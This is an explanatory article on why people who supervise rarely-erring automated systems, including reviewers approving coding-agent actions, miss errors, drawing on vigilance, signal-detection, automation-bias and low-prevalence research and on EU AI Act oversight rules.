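# Moral endurance and decision fatigue in people who supervise fast automated systems

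## The job of supervising a system that rarely errs

Supervisory control is work in which a machine performs a task and a person monitors it, approves its actions or steps in. Refinery operators and airline pilots have worked this way for decades. Many programmers now do too, checking code that software agents write and run. The supervisor usually has nothing to correct, but when something goes wrong, employers, courts and the public still expect the supervisor to answer for it.

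The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* (2026), traces research on this kind of work to the late 1970s, when Tom Sheridan and William Verplank studied undersea vehicles that could partly run themselves. They drew up a ten-level scale of how much the machine decides and how much the person does. Most purposes need fewer levels, and whether the person comes in before, during or after the action matters most for their attention and conscience.

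### Before, during or after

The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve each action before it happens. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works this way in its manual mode. The agent proposes a command, such as deleting a folder or sending files to a server, and waits for the user to accept or refuse. The user has therefore explicitly consented to any command that causes harm. Users may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

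In a control room, the process runs without anyone's approval and continues unless the operator stops it. The operator has to notice trouble without being prompted, and the power to stop the process is of little use when the instruments show no reason to use it. At the Texas City refinery in 2005, as Hallsworth recounts, a distillation tower overfilled while faulty level indicators gave a false picture of what was happening inside it.

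A drone crew's work includes both monitoring and approval. The pilot and sensor operator of an aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper sit at a ground station and can watch video for hours while the autopilot keeps the aircraft circling over one building. Releasing a weapon is closer to approval, because it takes a human decision each time. The crew can switch from one to the other within minutes.

Reviewing actions afterwards gives people time to think, but it means the actions happen unchecked. Online platforms moderate posts automatically on a huge scale, and EU law involves qualified staff only after an automated decision has been made, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers. Some companies let coding agents run overnight and review the finished work in the morning. Later review is reasonable when someone can undo the mistake, such as by restoring a wrongly removed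 post, but it comes too late to stop a password from leaking.

People also move from one arrangement to another without anyone deciding that they should. Anthropic studied its own users in early 2026. According to a summary by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, new users let the agent run with no approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* interprets this as a sign that users get better at judging when to look as their trust grows. That may be true, but a count of interruptions leaves out the harmful actions that nobody interrupted.

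### Four hundred actions a shift

For example, a reviewer who approves or refuses 400 proposed actions in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If one action in 2,000 is seriously wrong, the base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are bad before anyone has looked at a particular one, is 0.05%. At that rate, a bad action arrives about once in five shifts.

A reviewer who checks 400 actions per shift, of which one in 2,000 is bad, sees an average of one bad action every five shifts, but the number varies from week to week. If errors fall at random, the chance of at least one bad action in a given shift is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^400, or about 18%, and about 37% of five-shift weeks contain none. Over a working year of 220 shifts, the reviewer sees 88,000 actions, of which about 44 are bad.

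Stopping a bad action is a hit and approving it is a miss. Stopping a harmless one is a false alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the reviewer catches three-quarters of the bad actions and wrongly stops 1% of the good ones. The year then looks like this:

| | Seriously wrong (44) | Harmless (87,956) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stops it | 33 hits | 880 false alarms |
| Reviewer approves it | 11 misses | 87,076 correct approvals |

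Only 33 of this conscientious reviewer's 913 stops were justified, about one in 28. To the reviewer and whoever is waiting for the work, nearly every objection turns out to be a waste of time. A colleague who approved everything unread would be right 99.95% of the time but would miss all 44 errors.

False alarms and misses rarely do equal harm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives the example of a train that brakes for an object mistaken for a person, which may cause no more than a delay. Failing to brake for a real person can be fatal. A reviewer may therefore be right to accept many false alarms for each hit, provided that the employer accepts them too.

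Low base rates also make approval figures hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many users click through by reflex. The figure alone doesn't show this, because a flawless reviewer in the example above would approve 99.95%. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, the reviewer with 44 bad actions a year would stop six.

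This number warrants caution because Anthropic published it to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and because the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The result is probably a poor estimate for an engineer guarding a live database, but it casts doubt on the idea that a prompt on a screen ensures careful review.

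People might miss a command that is plainly dangerous once someone points to it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection and separates the steps at which it can fail. The sign of trouble has to be available in time, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Prior beliefs and the expected downsides of intervening affect that interpretation, and after 1,999 harmless actions, the person has a strong prior belief that the next one is harmless too.

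### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this job is hard. It discusses chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argues that the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, regardless of whether people do them well. In practice, these tasks are monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

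Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge concludes that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Psychologists call the decline in attention over time the vigilance decrement. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A worse difficulty is that the operator cannot check the machine's decisions one by one in real time, because the company installed it to decide faster or better than they can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear how reliable that judgement is if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place.

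Taking over is no easier. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor who must act at once lacks that feel. The monitor also has to take over when something is wrong with the plant, and running it then takes more skill than usual. Hallsworth sees the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot cut out at high altitude and the pilots, out of practice at flying by hand there, stalled the aircraft and misread their instruments.

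Better automation can therefore leave its supervisor worse prepared. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She describes the supervisor's job as "very boring but very responsible," with no chance to acquire or keep the qualities that the responsibility requires. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

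Only some of this applies to the reviewer with 400 actions. The half-hour limit comes from watching a source on which little happens, whereas the reviewer gets a new item every 72 seconds and has to respond to each. The reviewer also doesn't need to retrace an agent's reasoning to see that a command would wipe a customer database. The point about skill applies better, since people learn to recognise a bad script largely by writing scripts. The point about long success applies best. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once a system had run acceptably for a long time, and that does not depend on what is on the screen.

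Bainbridge argues from examples, with few measurements, and people do sometimes catch the machine's errors. Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a Soviet early-warning centre in September 1983, correctly judged that alarms reporting an American nuclear attack were false. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reply to Bainbridge, holds that the variability of human performance is an asset and that few of the usual safety remedies would work without it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds that operators have caught automated errors in some settings, but that training and displays of the system's confidence help inconsistently. Automation tends to leave people with work they do badly, though how badly depends on the work.

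### Too much checking and too little to do

Bainbridge describes an operator who is mostly bored. Hallsworth argues that people who supervise generative AI also face a "verification burden", the effort of judging output that they did not produce and that comes from reasoning they cannot inspect, when the system sounds as if it is checking itself. He calls the opposite problem "vigilance atrophy", the slackening of attention that comes from too little stimulation. He points out that both can affect the same person on the same day.

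In the morning, the reviewer's queue holds routine, harmless file edits, and the 72 seconds allotted to each is far more than it needs. After lunch, the agent starts proposing long scripts in an unfamiliar part of the codebase, each with a fluent explanation of why it is safe. Reading one properly takes ten minutes, so seven take more than an hour, and the schedule allows an hour for fifty actions. A manager who sees only the daily total of 400 actions can't tell the two kinds of work apart.

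Distinguishing overloaded supervisors from underloaded ones is useful because their remedies conflict. For the overloaded, Hallsworth suggests limiting how many systems one person supervises and setting aside time free of oversight, but having fewer systems to supervise would make a bored reviewer more bored. For the underloaded, he suggests practice at the work the machine has taken over.

Hallsworth's evidence is stronger for overload than for understimulation. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. That association doesn't establish that oversight caused the fatigue, and Hallsworth is uncomfortable with the researchers' label for it, "AI brain fry". For understimulation, he relies on older automation research and on forecasts about radiologists and compliance officers. He cites no study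 that measured both states in the same worker over one day, so the combination remains a plausible conjecture.

### What EU law expects of the overseer

Lawmakers have meanwhile written the human supervisor into statute. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a class that includes AI used in hiring, credit decisions and biometric identification. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current consolidated text, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to the task must be in a position to:

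- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it with a stop button or similar procedure

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

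None of this binds anyone yet. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 listed 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 as the starting dates for most of the high-risk rules. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

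Hallsworth complains that the EU AI Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. He is wrong about skills, because Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But he has a point about attention and motivation. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits the length of a shift or the number of decisions per hour, and the phrase "necessary support" is a weak basis for either limit. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias also rests on the assumption that awareness protects people from it, which is an empirical question.

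The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the EU's privacy authority, called many common assumptions about human monitors overly optimistic. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that the gap is in competence, because a regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene but not that they can still tell when they should.

### Moral endurance

Even a competent reviewer may let a suspicious action through. Suppose that late on a Thursday, the 1,500th action a reviewer has checked that week looks slightly odd. The reviewer knows enough to be suspicious and has the authority to refuse, but expects from experience that an objection will prove groundless and annoy somebody. Whether the reviewer stops to ask depends partly on whether they still feel responsible for the outcome.

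The reviewer needs moral endurance, which is the capacity to keep treating a supervised system's outcomes as one's own concern, and to question or stop the system when there is reason, even through long periods without error. This is a working definition, since the term is not established in psychology or ethics. The relevant research comes from separate fields that mostly study other subjects.

Over hours and years, a person supervising a system that rarely errs could lose the ability to notice errors, the willingness to check for them, or the sense of being responsible at all. Approval fatigue, the habit of granting requests unread after many harmless ones, would be a loss of willingness to check. A tired reviewer and a reviewer who has stopped caring may approve the same bad command, but a rest break might help only the tired one. It therefore matters how moral burden, the weight of being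 answerable for harm, differs from mental effort. The practical question is which of these capacities training can strengthen, and where employers would have to change the work instead.

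## Why attention to rare events declines over time

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display goes back to wartime research on radar. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British airmen were missing German submarines on their airborne radar screens. After studying their working conditions, he recreated the essentials in a laboratory. For two hours, observers watched a pointer like a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain white background. They had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps instead of one, and nothing else happened. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

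Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth could also reduce or even eliminate the decline with a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call is hardly a rest, so it seems unlikely that exhaustion alone caused the decline. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because then the urging should have helped.

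The curve of declining attention is an average over many people. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, point out that individuals rarely follow it closely, and that some studies find no decline. Ending every watch at 30 minutes would therefore be too late for some people and too early for others.

### Vigilance, arousal and alertness

Researchers often use "vigilance" to mean being awake or concentrating. Hemmerich and colleagues limit it to the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical events. They define arousal as the body's general readiness to react, and alertness as the psychological side of the same state. Neither is directed at anything in particular, so a night-shift worker who has had two coffees can be fully alert while thinking about a holiday.

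Vigilance and sustained attention are both directed at an object, but they differ in how much processing the object demands. Driving down an empty motorway takes vigilance, while driving through a city at rush hour takes sustained attention. A reviewer who approves 400 actions a shift needs vigilance when the queue holds routine file edits and sustained attention when it holds long, unfamiliar scripts.

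Researchers don't agree on how to use the terms "vigilance" and "sustained attention". Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, use "vigilance" for broad, diffuse readiness and reserve "sustained attention" for the focused kind. Klein and Feltmate think the dictionary definition of vigilance, being watchful for danger, was already clear enough.

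Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish the ability to spot a rare signal and decide what to do about it from the ability to react quickly to something that always needs a reaction. Caffeine and exercise affect the two differently. An employer who uses a reaction-time test to check whether reviewers are fit for work would measure how quickly they react, although the job depends on spotting the rare bad command.

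### Sensitivity and criterion

A watcher who catches fewer bad cases may have become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or may only want more evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by using false alarms as well as hits. In this theory, each case gives the watcher an impression of how bad it is. The impressions from harmless and bad cases form two overlapping bell curves, and the watcher objects when an impression is above a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves is the watcher's sensitivity, written d′, and the position of the cut-off is the criterion.

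The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose that a watcher starts with 85% hits and 5% false alarms. Then d′ is 1.036 − (−1.645), or about 2.68. An hour later, hits have fallen to 70%. What has happened depends on the false alarms:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Cut-off, in standard deviations above the average harmless case |
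|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 1.64 |
| Only the criterion has moved | 70% | 1.6% | 2.68 | 2.16 |
| Sensitivity has dropped | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 1.64 |

In a year of 88,000 actions, 44 of them bad, either a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity lets six or seven more bad actions through. The loss of sensitivity has no offsetting benefit, but the stricter criterion also cuts false alarms from about 4,400 to about 1,400. Using the stricter criterion is worthwhile if a miss does less harm than roughly 450 false alarms, which may be true of a misplaced folder but is surely false of a wiped customer database.

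The two problems also call for different remedies. A reviewer whose criterion has moved can still tell good commands from bad ones, so an employer can help by reducing the consequences of groundless objections or by reminding people of the harm a miss can cause. The same measures would backfire on a reviewer who has lost sensitivity. To return to an 85% hit rate only by objecting more readily, that reviewer would have to stop nearly 13% of harmless actions, or more than 11,000 a year. A clearer display or more time per item would make more sense here.

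Researchers also suggested as early as 1963 that the watcher may not be attending to the display at all. If someone daydreams through 18% of the items and responds to none of those, hits fall from 85% to 70% and false alarms from 5% to about 4.1%. The calculated d′ then falls to about 2.26 and the cut-off rises slightly, even though the watcher's eyes and standards haven't changed. Klein and Feltmate warn that such lapses are hard to tell apart from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

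The evidence has conflicted from the start. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that time on watch makes people stricter about what they report as a signal (a criterion shift), although detections in their study had not fallen. In the same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe a later review that listed more than ten studies with no such loss, while five studies that did find one used the same type of clock test and came from the same two researchers. Some early investigators proposed that the result depends on the pace of events, with criterion shifts dominating when events come slowly and losses of sensitivity growing as they come faster. One item every 72 seconds is very slow by laboratory standards.

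Newer methods, which estimate lapses separately, tend to support the same conclusion. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, the first study of this type linked the decline to a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses, but later studies confirmed only the criterion and the lapses as robust predictors. A stricter criterion can also look like a loss of sensitivity when false alarms are already close to zero and have little room to fall, which is another reason to doubt the older reports of lost sensitivity. A reviewer who approves a bad command late in the day can therefore probably still recognise one, and more likely wasn't really looking or noticed something odd and let it go.

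### Four explanations for the decline

Researchers still disagree about why people lapse or become stricter. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, treat this as one of the central open questions after more than 75 years of research.

The main explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the watcher can replenish it. This explanation predicts a steeper decline in attention on harder tasks and gives no reason to expect that a bonus would help. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several experiments in which greater demands led to a steeper decline, and one in which lack of sleep made the decline worse.

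Much of the support for this view comes from tasks that make people hold something in memory, and that evidence has weakened. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, analysed 57 students who spent 40 minutes looking for signs of a collision in pairs of coloured letters. One group could find the answer by comparing the two letters on the screen, while the other had to remember which combination meant danger. The memory group's performance declined more steeply only when the analysis counted answers given after a deadline as misses, apparently because remembering took longer.

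Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, had 30 adults judge the lengths of lines, either against each other or against a remembered standard. They expected more false alarms when the task required memory, but found fewer. Accuracy fell from 91% to 89% after the first quarter, and the memory load did not make the decline steeper. These two experiments are evidence against the idea that sustained watching drains a separate store of memory resources, although a more general resource could still run down.

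Other psychologists think attention declines because watching demands too little. A monotonous task is boring, so attention drifts to private thoughts and responses become automatic. If so, people should do worse on duller tasks and better when they have more to do. In experiments, people have done worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and they report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on.

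But boredom alone can't explain why harder discriminations often make the decline steeper. It also doesn't easily explain the effects of payment. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which rewards for accuracy raised performance throughout the task but didn't change the rate of decline. If people were losing focus because they didn't care enough, the money should have slowed the decline.

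Both sides may be right about different tasks. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady under intermediate load. This would fit Hallsworth's description of supervisors who are overloaded in some hours and bored in others, but the result hasn't always replicated.

Resource-control theory is an attempt to combine the two accounts. According to the theory, the mind wanders by default, and to stay on task people need executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Total attention stays constant, but control weakens over time, so more attention goes to daydreams. If this is right, control and vigilance should decline together, and people whose control does not weaken should keep detecting signals.

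Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested whether the two decline together, using data from 589 people (617 before exclusions). For 33 minutes, participants reported the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. Occasionally the central arrow was visibly out of line, and they had to press a different key. Over the session, surrounding arrows that pointed the other way disrupted them more, which indicates weaker control, and they missed more of the displaced arrows. Detection fell faster in the third of the sample whose control weakened most than in the third whose control held up.

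That supports the theory only weakly. The correlation between the two declines was −0.14, so they shared about 2% of their variation, and people whose control did not weaken still missed more signals over time. The measure of change in control was unreliable, so the true link may be stronger. Luna and colleagues also describe an experiment in which another team tired out people's executive control before a vigilance task and found no effect on the decline.

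According to the opportunity-cost account, attention declines because people shift it from the display to other things, such as planning dinner, when those start to seem more worthwhile, not because a mental resource runs out. They often do this without noticing. If so, the decline should disappear when watching the display is worth as much in the last minute as in the first. Ordinary bonuses don't achieve this, because there is less left to win as the session goes on.

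Esterman and colleagues designed a task to keep the stakes constant. City and mountain scenes faded into one another about every 800 milliseconds for ten minutes. Participants had to press a key for each city and hold back for the mountains, which made up 10% of the images. They started with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents for each mistaken press. In the other, they would lose the whole $18 if they pressed for one particular mountain, marked by a green outline. The researchers told them this mountain could appear at any time, but it always came after the ten minutes they analysed.

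Eighteen people did the small-loss version and then the large-loss version. Their sensitivity (d′) fell by about 0.08 a minute with small losses and by about 0.01 a minute with the large loss, which is statistically indistinguishable from no decline. But when another group did the large-loss version first, their d′ fell by about 0.1 a minute, as steeply as in ordinary vigilance tasks. Two follow-up experiments with 18 people each included three more large-loss runs, none of which showed a significant decline in accuracy.

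Four of the five large-loss runs therefore went as the opportunity-cost account predicts. Esterman and colleagues suspect that the effect is most reliable once people have practised, though in one follow-up the decline was absent even the first time people did the task. The groups were small, and the task lasted only ten minutes. Even so, exhaustion is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the decline, since a stake of $18 sometimes removed it.

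In principle, the reviewer of 400 actions is always in the large-loss condition, since any command could wipe the database. But it may not feel that way after a year in which nearly every command was harmless. Esterman's participants, by contrast, knew that their marked mountain would appear within minutes.

Rann and Almor tried to distinguish between three explanations for the decline by having 123 people, across two experiments, do a detection task and a driving task at the same time for about 12 minutes. Exhaustion should show up most when targets come quickly, and boredom when they come slowly. If people are shifting their attention to where it is most useful, one task should improve while the other gets worse. The timing of the decline varied with the measure and the pace of the targets, and Rann and Almor conclude that all three explanations are partly true. They may well be right,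 but this makes it difficult to predict how a particular supervisor's attention will change on a particular job.

### Vigilance in working conditions

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in attention is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter forces people to watch something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people on surveillance duty also get worse at detecting critical events. Hancock's objection still deserves a serious test, because supervisors at work usually have several things to do and some stake in the outcome.

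At the University of Central Florida, 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The software proposed answers to two image tasks, and the student had to confirm or change each answer before time ran out. One task was counting green diamonds on a map, and the other was checking whether the software had marked only enemy tanks, which looked very similar to friendly ones. The software was right 86.7% of the time for some students and 60% for the rest.

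Students with the less reliable software judged the tanks with fairly steady accuracy for the first 45 minutes, then did worse over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. Among those with the better software, accuracy dipped for less time. On the easier diamond task, accuracy was erratic in the first hour but largely held up in the second. The decline came later than the one Mackworth found and mostly affected the harder task.

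The recovery at the end came without any rest. Students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and they probably made a final effort. An exhausted supply of attention should not refill because the end is in sight, although extra motivation might make up for a partial shortage. Students also followed the software's advice about the tanks less as time went on, whereas fatigue might be expected to make them follow it more. However, this software was wrong far more often than the agents in the reviewer's queue, and people may check a highly reliable system differently.

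*Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites evidence of much faster declines. The evidence comes from a scoping review, a survey that maps the research on a topic, by Sharpe and other colleagues. The review covered military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and water safety work, and reported that performance consistently deteriorates within 5 to 15 minutes. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker use this finding to argue that attention may have a fixed biological ceiling, though they call this an open question.

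They also say that partial eta-squared frequently exceeded 0.70, and wrongly conclude that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. Partial eta-squared is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the leftover error, so it ignores all other sources of variation. Suppose that scores vary by 100 units in total, of which 80 come from lasting differences between people, 14 from time on task and 6 from error. Partial eta-squared is then 14/(14 + 6), or 0.70, but time on task explains only 14% of the total. Partial eta-squared also doesn't show how many signals people missed. It can be very high when detection rates fall by only two percentage points, if the drop is nearly the same for everyone.

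The largest test in real work, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), examined how 360 specialists in England read the mammograms of more than a million women. Their cancer detection rate didn't change over 200 consecutive cases, which takes most of them more than two hours. Over the same run, their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%.

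The drop in recall rate looks like a shift in criterion that did no measurable harm. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the specialists start out so cautious that the women they stop recalling are those with only the slightest signs of disease. After a break of 20 minutes or more, the recall rate rose part of the way back. Difficult cases at the start of a session can't explain the drop, because in part of the data two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders and both showed it.

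The same change in behaviour that was harmless in one country may have reduced correct detections in another. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and correct detections fell by 5%. The Norwegian researchers could not rule out that the readers had put difficult cases aside for later, so the drop in detections is uncertain.

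The English result also strengthens the objection that experienced operators compensate for the limits found in laboratory studies of students. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge this argument, which holds that experts use their knowledge of the situation and its procedures to direct their attention. Evidence from lifeguards supports a weaker version. In *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, Sharpe and Smith (2024) found that detection of drowning incidents declined over time at every level of experience, but more experienced lifeguards kept up a high level for longer.

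Besides experience, the mammography specialists may have benefited from setting their own pace and choosing when to take breaks. A reviewer with a quota of 400 actions can do neither. The specialists also had far more to find, since about one woman in 122 had cancer, while only one action in 2,000 is bad. Signals are even more frequent in laboratory studies. The students who watched for collisions in pairs of letters saw 40 danger signals in 40 minutes, almost as many as the number of bad actions the reviewer sees in a year.

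## Why people check less when a system is almost always right

Rare signals are easy to miss, even for someone who has just started work. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press report, specialists missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common. The English specialists whose detection rate held steady over 200 cases may therefore have been missing a steady share of cancers from the first case.

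A machine's good record gives its supervisors further reasons to look less closely. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant because it has been reliable, as when a reviewer stops reading scripts because the last thousand were fine. Automation bias means following a system's output instead of examining the case oneself, as when a reviewer approves a script because the agent called it safe. This can happen on the first day. Neither requires tiredness, whereas the vigilance decrement grows with time on watch.

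Automation bias leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and others in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

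*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency and bias overlap and that inattention contributes to both. It reports both in experts as well as novices, and concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If so, the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of the bias will not be enough to prevent it. However, Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, cites one study in which training helped and another that conflicts with it.

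### Steady reliability and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance. Forty people did a flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine failed. For some, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

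After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of its failures. Time on watch cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been at work equally long. The difference took a while to appear, which suggests that people first had to learn what the routine was like. Someone who learned that yesterday could presumably be complacent in the first minute of today's shift, but this is an inference from the result.

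The experiment compared automated routines of steady reliability with routines whose reliability changed, and some of the steady routines performed poorly throughout. It is often taken to show that people stop checking reliable machines, but predictability may matter as much as a good record.

The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that the busy participants had moved their attention from the automated task to the manual ones, which nobody else would do for them. The reviewer of 400 actions a shift has no fuel to manage but faces a similar conflict, because spending more time on one script leaves less for the others.

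Automation bias can occur even when people have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found it in single-task medical work, such as interpreting electrocardiograms. They also describe an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with software that sometimes gave wrong advice. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased errors of commission by 65.8% compared with having no software, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong.

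### Rare targets in visual search

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they have no automated system to rely on. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects in displays that imitated X-rayed baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

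Checking less differs from the failures of attention on Mackworth's clock, where the signal was gone in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work the image stays until the viewer moves on. The commands a reviewer checks also stay on the screen, so a bad one gets through because the reviewer stopped looking too soon or decided that it was fine.

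The usual explanation is that people need stronger evidence before reporting a target when they expect not to find one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift as a consistent finding and tests whether feedback makes it larger, using 62 comparisons from 29 publications. There is good reason to suspect it does, because people who hear after each trial whether they were right are told almost every time that there was nothing to find. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells, the effect appeared only with such feedback.

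When a reviewer stops a command without good reason, someone complains within minutes, but a wrongly approved command may go unnoticed for months. If the feedback account is right, this imbalance should raise the reviewer's criterion for stopping a command more than accurate feedback on every decision would.

A newer explanation is mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. But the researchers deliberately gave no feedback, so their experiment may have left out much of what makes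 people stricter. Each explanation could be right in different workplaces.

Some misses happen because people respond too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people responded faster when targets were rare, and they could catch many of their mistakes when allowed to correct their last response. People reviewing a coding agent's actions rarely get that chance, because a command they approve by mistake can delete a folder before they notice the error. Later work has also found that the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, is hard to eliminate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among the people who show it.

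Few of these experiments come near the reviewer's base rate of one in 2,000. The closest evidence comes from *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, an analysis of millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about baggage screening. Detection fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared, and it was extremely low for the rarest items. Unlike the reviewer, the players had nothing at stake. The frequencies also refer to particular types of item, not to forbidden items as a whole, which makes the result more worrying for the reviewer. If all bad actions together make up one in 2,000, any one kind, such as a script that copies a password into a log file, is rarer still.

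### Experiments with AI advice

Recent experiments suggest that expertise still offers limited protection against relying too much on AI advice. Jovchevski and colleagues report a 2025 study by Rosbach and others in which 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they dropped their own assessment for the AI's. The change improved the answer 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

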